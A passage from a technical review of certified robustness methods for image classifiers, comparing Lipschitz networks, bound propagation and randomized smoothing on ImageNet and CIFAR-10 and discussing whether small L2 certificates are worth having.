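The steps are so small that a few terms of the exponential series are enough, and the program restores exact orthogonality once per pass through the training data. LipNeXt also drops convolutions. A single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly reversing the sign of every value. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix them.

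With these savings, Hu and colleagues trained networks of up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, certified accuracy rose from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network to 22.4%. At radius 0.14, it reached 41.2%. They trained a separate network for each radius. The one for 1.0 classified 41.0% of clean images correctly, and the one for 0.14 classified 57.0% correctly. Training for a larger radius therefore trades clean accuracy for robustness to larger perturbations, much as raising σ does in smoothing.

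Larger networks did not always have higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images again helped, and a network with 512 million parameters then reached 92.7% clean accuracy, with certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42.

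The certificates are probably well short of the networks' true robustness. For a mid-sized BRONet at radius 0.42 on CIFAR-10, Lai and colleagues certified 40.4% of images, while AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, left 62.6% correctly classified. The true worst-case accuracy lies between these figures. Unlike smoothing, Lipschitz networks also cannot use the standard attention layers that transformers depend on, because no single Lipschitz constant covers such a layer for all inputs. Researchers have built modified versions, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

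Bound propagation, which pushes limits through an existing network layer by layer, has also improved. Limits computed separately for each neuron ignore much of the L2 constraint. In a ball of radius R, any one of n coordinates can change by R, but if all n change equally, each can change by only R/√n. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses semidefinite programming, a type of optimization over matrices, to keep this restriction. For a network with one neuron and a ball centred at zero, the resulting bound is provably up to √n times tighter. The method's bounds were tighter than those of other leading verifiers on a range of networks, some with more than 2 million parameters and 65,000 neurons. Those networks are large for a verifier, but the best ImageNet smoothing results use a classifier with 87 million parameters and a denoiser with another 552 million.

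Dhar and colleagues combine Lipschitz layers with random noise inside the network and report 41.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0. Their proof has a gap. They show that each block of the network can at most double a distance, then conclude that the same is true of a stack of blocks, but two blocks could multiply the distance by four, and ten by more than a thousand. Their ImageNet baseline is also hard to believe, because they report 0% for standard smoothing at radius 0.5 and σ = 0.25, where Cohen and colleagues certified 49%.

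### Deterministic certificates can be wrong too

Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering the chance requires many more samples. The second claim is overstated, because allowing a much smaller chance of failure barely reduces the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify. Their stronger objection is that smoothing has to run the network thousands of times per image, which has kept most published tests to 1,000 images or fewer.

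A Lipschitz certificate has no sampling error, but the program that computes it can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray formally checked the reference program for GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz method from 2021, and found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

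The power method, a common way of estimating a matrix's spectral norm, has a related weakness. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Other methods avoid this by approaching the value from above. Rounding can also make the radius too large. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format, and each of its 32 blocks uses three orthogonal factors. If rounding let every factor stretch some direction by 0.1%, the combined constant could reach 1.10, which would make the stated radius 10% too large.

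### Which results can be compared

The table compares the strongest of these results with those from 2019. Smoothing certificates have a failure probability of up to 0.001 for each image, while Lipschitz certificates are deterministic. The last column gives the number of runs of the whole base classifier, including the denoiser if there is one.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Clean | Certified | Guarantee | Runs per image |
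|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.14 | BRONet, Lai and colleagues | 52.3% | 40.7% | Deterministic | 1 |
| ImageNet, 0.14 | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% | Deterministic | 1 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | Noise training, Cohen and colleagues | 67% | 49% | Probabilistic | 100,000 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | Diffusion, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 74% | Probabilistic | 10,000 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Noise training, Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 37% | Probabilistic | 100,000 |
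| ImageNet, 1.0 | Diffusion, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 64% | Probabilistic | 10,000 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% | Deterministic | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.42 | BRONet, Lai and colleagues | 87.2% | 54.5% | Deterministic | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.42 | LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 55.8% | Deterministic | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Adversarial training, Salman and colleagues | 80.1% | 63.4% | Probabilistic | Up to 100,000 |
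| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Diffusion, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | 62.8% | Probabilistic | 10,000 |

Rows with the same dataset and radius report the same metric, though on different numbers of test images. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, LipNeXt, the deterministic method, reaches 22.4% certified accuracy. The low end of the plausible range for the diffusion method is 54%, more than twice as high. The gap is partly due to training data, since the diffusion method starts from large pretrained networks, while LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet.

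Rows with different radii can sometimes be compared, because a classifier's certified accuracy at one radius is a lower bound on its certified accuracy at any smaller radius. The smoothed classifier that certified 49% of ImageNet at radius 0.5 in 2019 must have certified at least 49% at radius 0.14, which is more than either of the Lipschitz networks of 2025 and 2026 certified at that radius.

The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. By the same argument, Salman and colleagues' classifier certifies at least 63.4% at radius 0.42, well above LipNeXt's 55.8%. At radius 0.14 it is unclear which approach is better, because LipNeXt certifies 81.7% and the best adversarially trained classifier for small radii certifies between 74.9% (its result at radius 0.25) and 84.3% (its clean accuracy). So a certificate that takes one run may be as good as one that takes thousands when the images are small and the perturbations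 are very small.

### Is a small L2 ball worth certifying?

Many changes that leave a picture's meaning intact have an L2 norm far larger than 1.0 or even 3.0. Turning three black pixels white already gives a norm of 3. In a 224 by 224 pixel image that is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes a whole column, for a norm of about 26. A person wouldn't care about that difference, but it is far larger than any radius certified in the table.

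Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates may currently offer more "security theater" than security. The guarantee generally doesn't cover rotations, shifts, or attacks that plant a hidden trigger during training or steal the model. They worry most about what users will conclude from the word "guaranteed", because an operator who believes the model is certified against adversarial examples may see no need for other protection.

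Cullen and colleagues also object that an adversarial example can itself receive a certificate, so only the absence of a certificate gives the operator reliable information. But they acknowledge that a certificate for the received image also covers the clean image if the perturbation is within the certified radius. The classifier then gives both images the same label, so if that label is wrong, the attacker did not cause the error. Certified accuracy adds an average guarantee for images like those in the test set. A certified accuracy of 64% at radius 1.0 means that, for 64% of the test images, no attacker limited to that radius can make the smoothed classifier give the wrong label.

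Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker. No successful perturbation lies within a published radius, so an attacker can skip that region when searching for one. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. But the usual threat model assumes that the attacker knows the network and can therefore compute the radius, so secrecy protects mainly against attackers who know less.

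Two years earlier, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defended the field against several of these objections in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. They concede that real attackers do not keep to a small ball, that few can control every pixel exactly, and that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and rarely use certified defences. But they still consider resistance to small perturbations a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses. A ball has an exact definition, unlike "looks the same to a person", and a model that fails inside the ball will also fail against any attacker who can do more. Certification also ends the cycle in which each new defence lasts only until somebody finds a better attack.

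The minimum-requirement argument is sound, but it doesn't establish that a model certified inside a small ball will resist anything outside it. BRONet provides a little evidence on this. Lai and colleagues tested a version trained only for L2 robustness on CIFAR-10 against attacks that may change every colour value slightly. With changes of up to 2/255, it classified 68.8% of images correctly, more than the 65.8% of SABR, a method designed for such attacks. With changes of up to 8/255, its accuracy fell to 21.0%, against 35.7% for SABR. Changing every value by 2/255 gives an L2 norm of 0.43, close to the radius of 0.42 used in training, while 8/255 gives 1.74. In this test, L2 training protected the model well against another type of attack when the changes were about as large in L2 norm as those it was trained for, but much less when they were four times as large.

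A defender can also use certificates while the system is running, by having it withhold any prediction that isn't certified at the required radius. In the table, Hedayatnia and colleagues' classifier labels 79% of ImageNet images correctly and certifies 64% at radius 1.0. Requiring that radius would therefore withhold the correct answer for 15% of images, even if nobody attacked the system.

Mangal and colleagues argue that this loss is not inevitable. Suppose that any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier scores each label by the negative of the distance from the input to the nearest possible image with that label. Each score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance the input moves, so the margin between two scores changes by at most 2. On a genuine image, the correct label's score exceeds every other score by at least 2r, which certifies a radius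 of r. Such a classifier would be accurate, robust and easy to certify.

It would also need every possible image of every label, whereas a real network has to generalize from examples. More data should help if lack of examples is the main obstacle, and so far it does. Brau and colleagues cite a study of CIFAR-10 by Prach and Lampert (2025), in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy.
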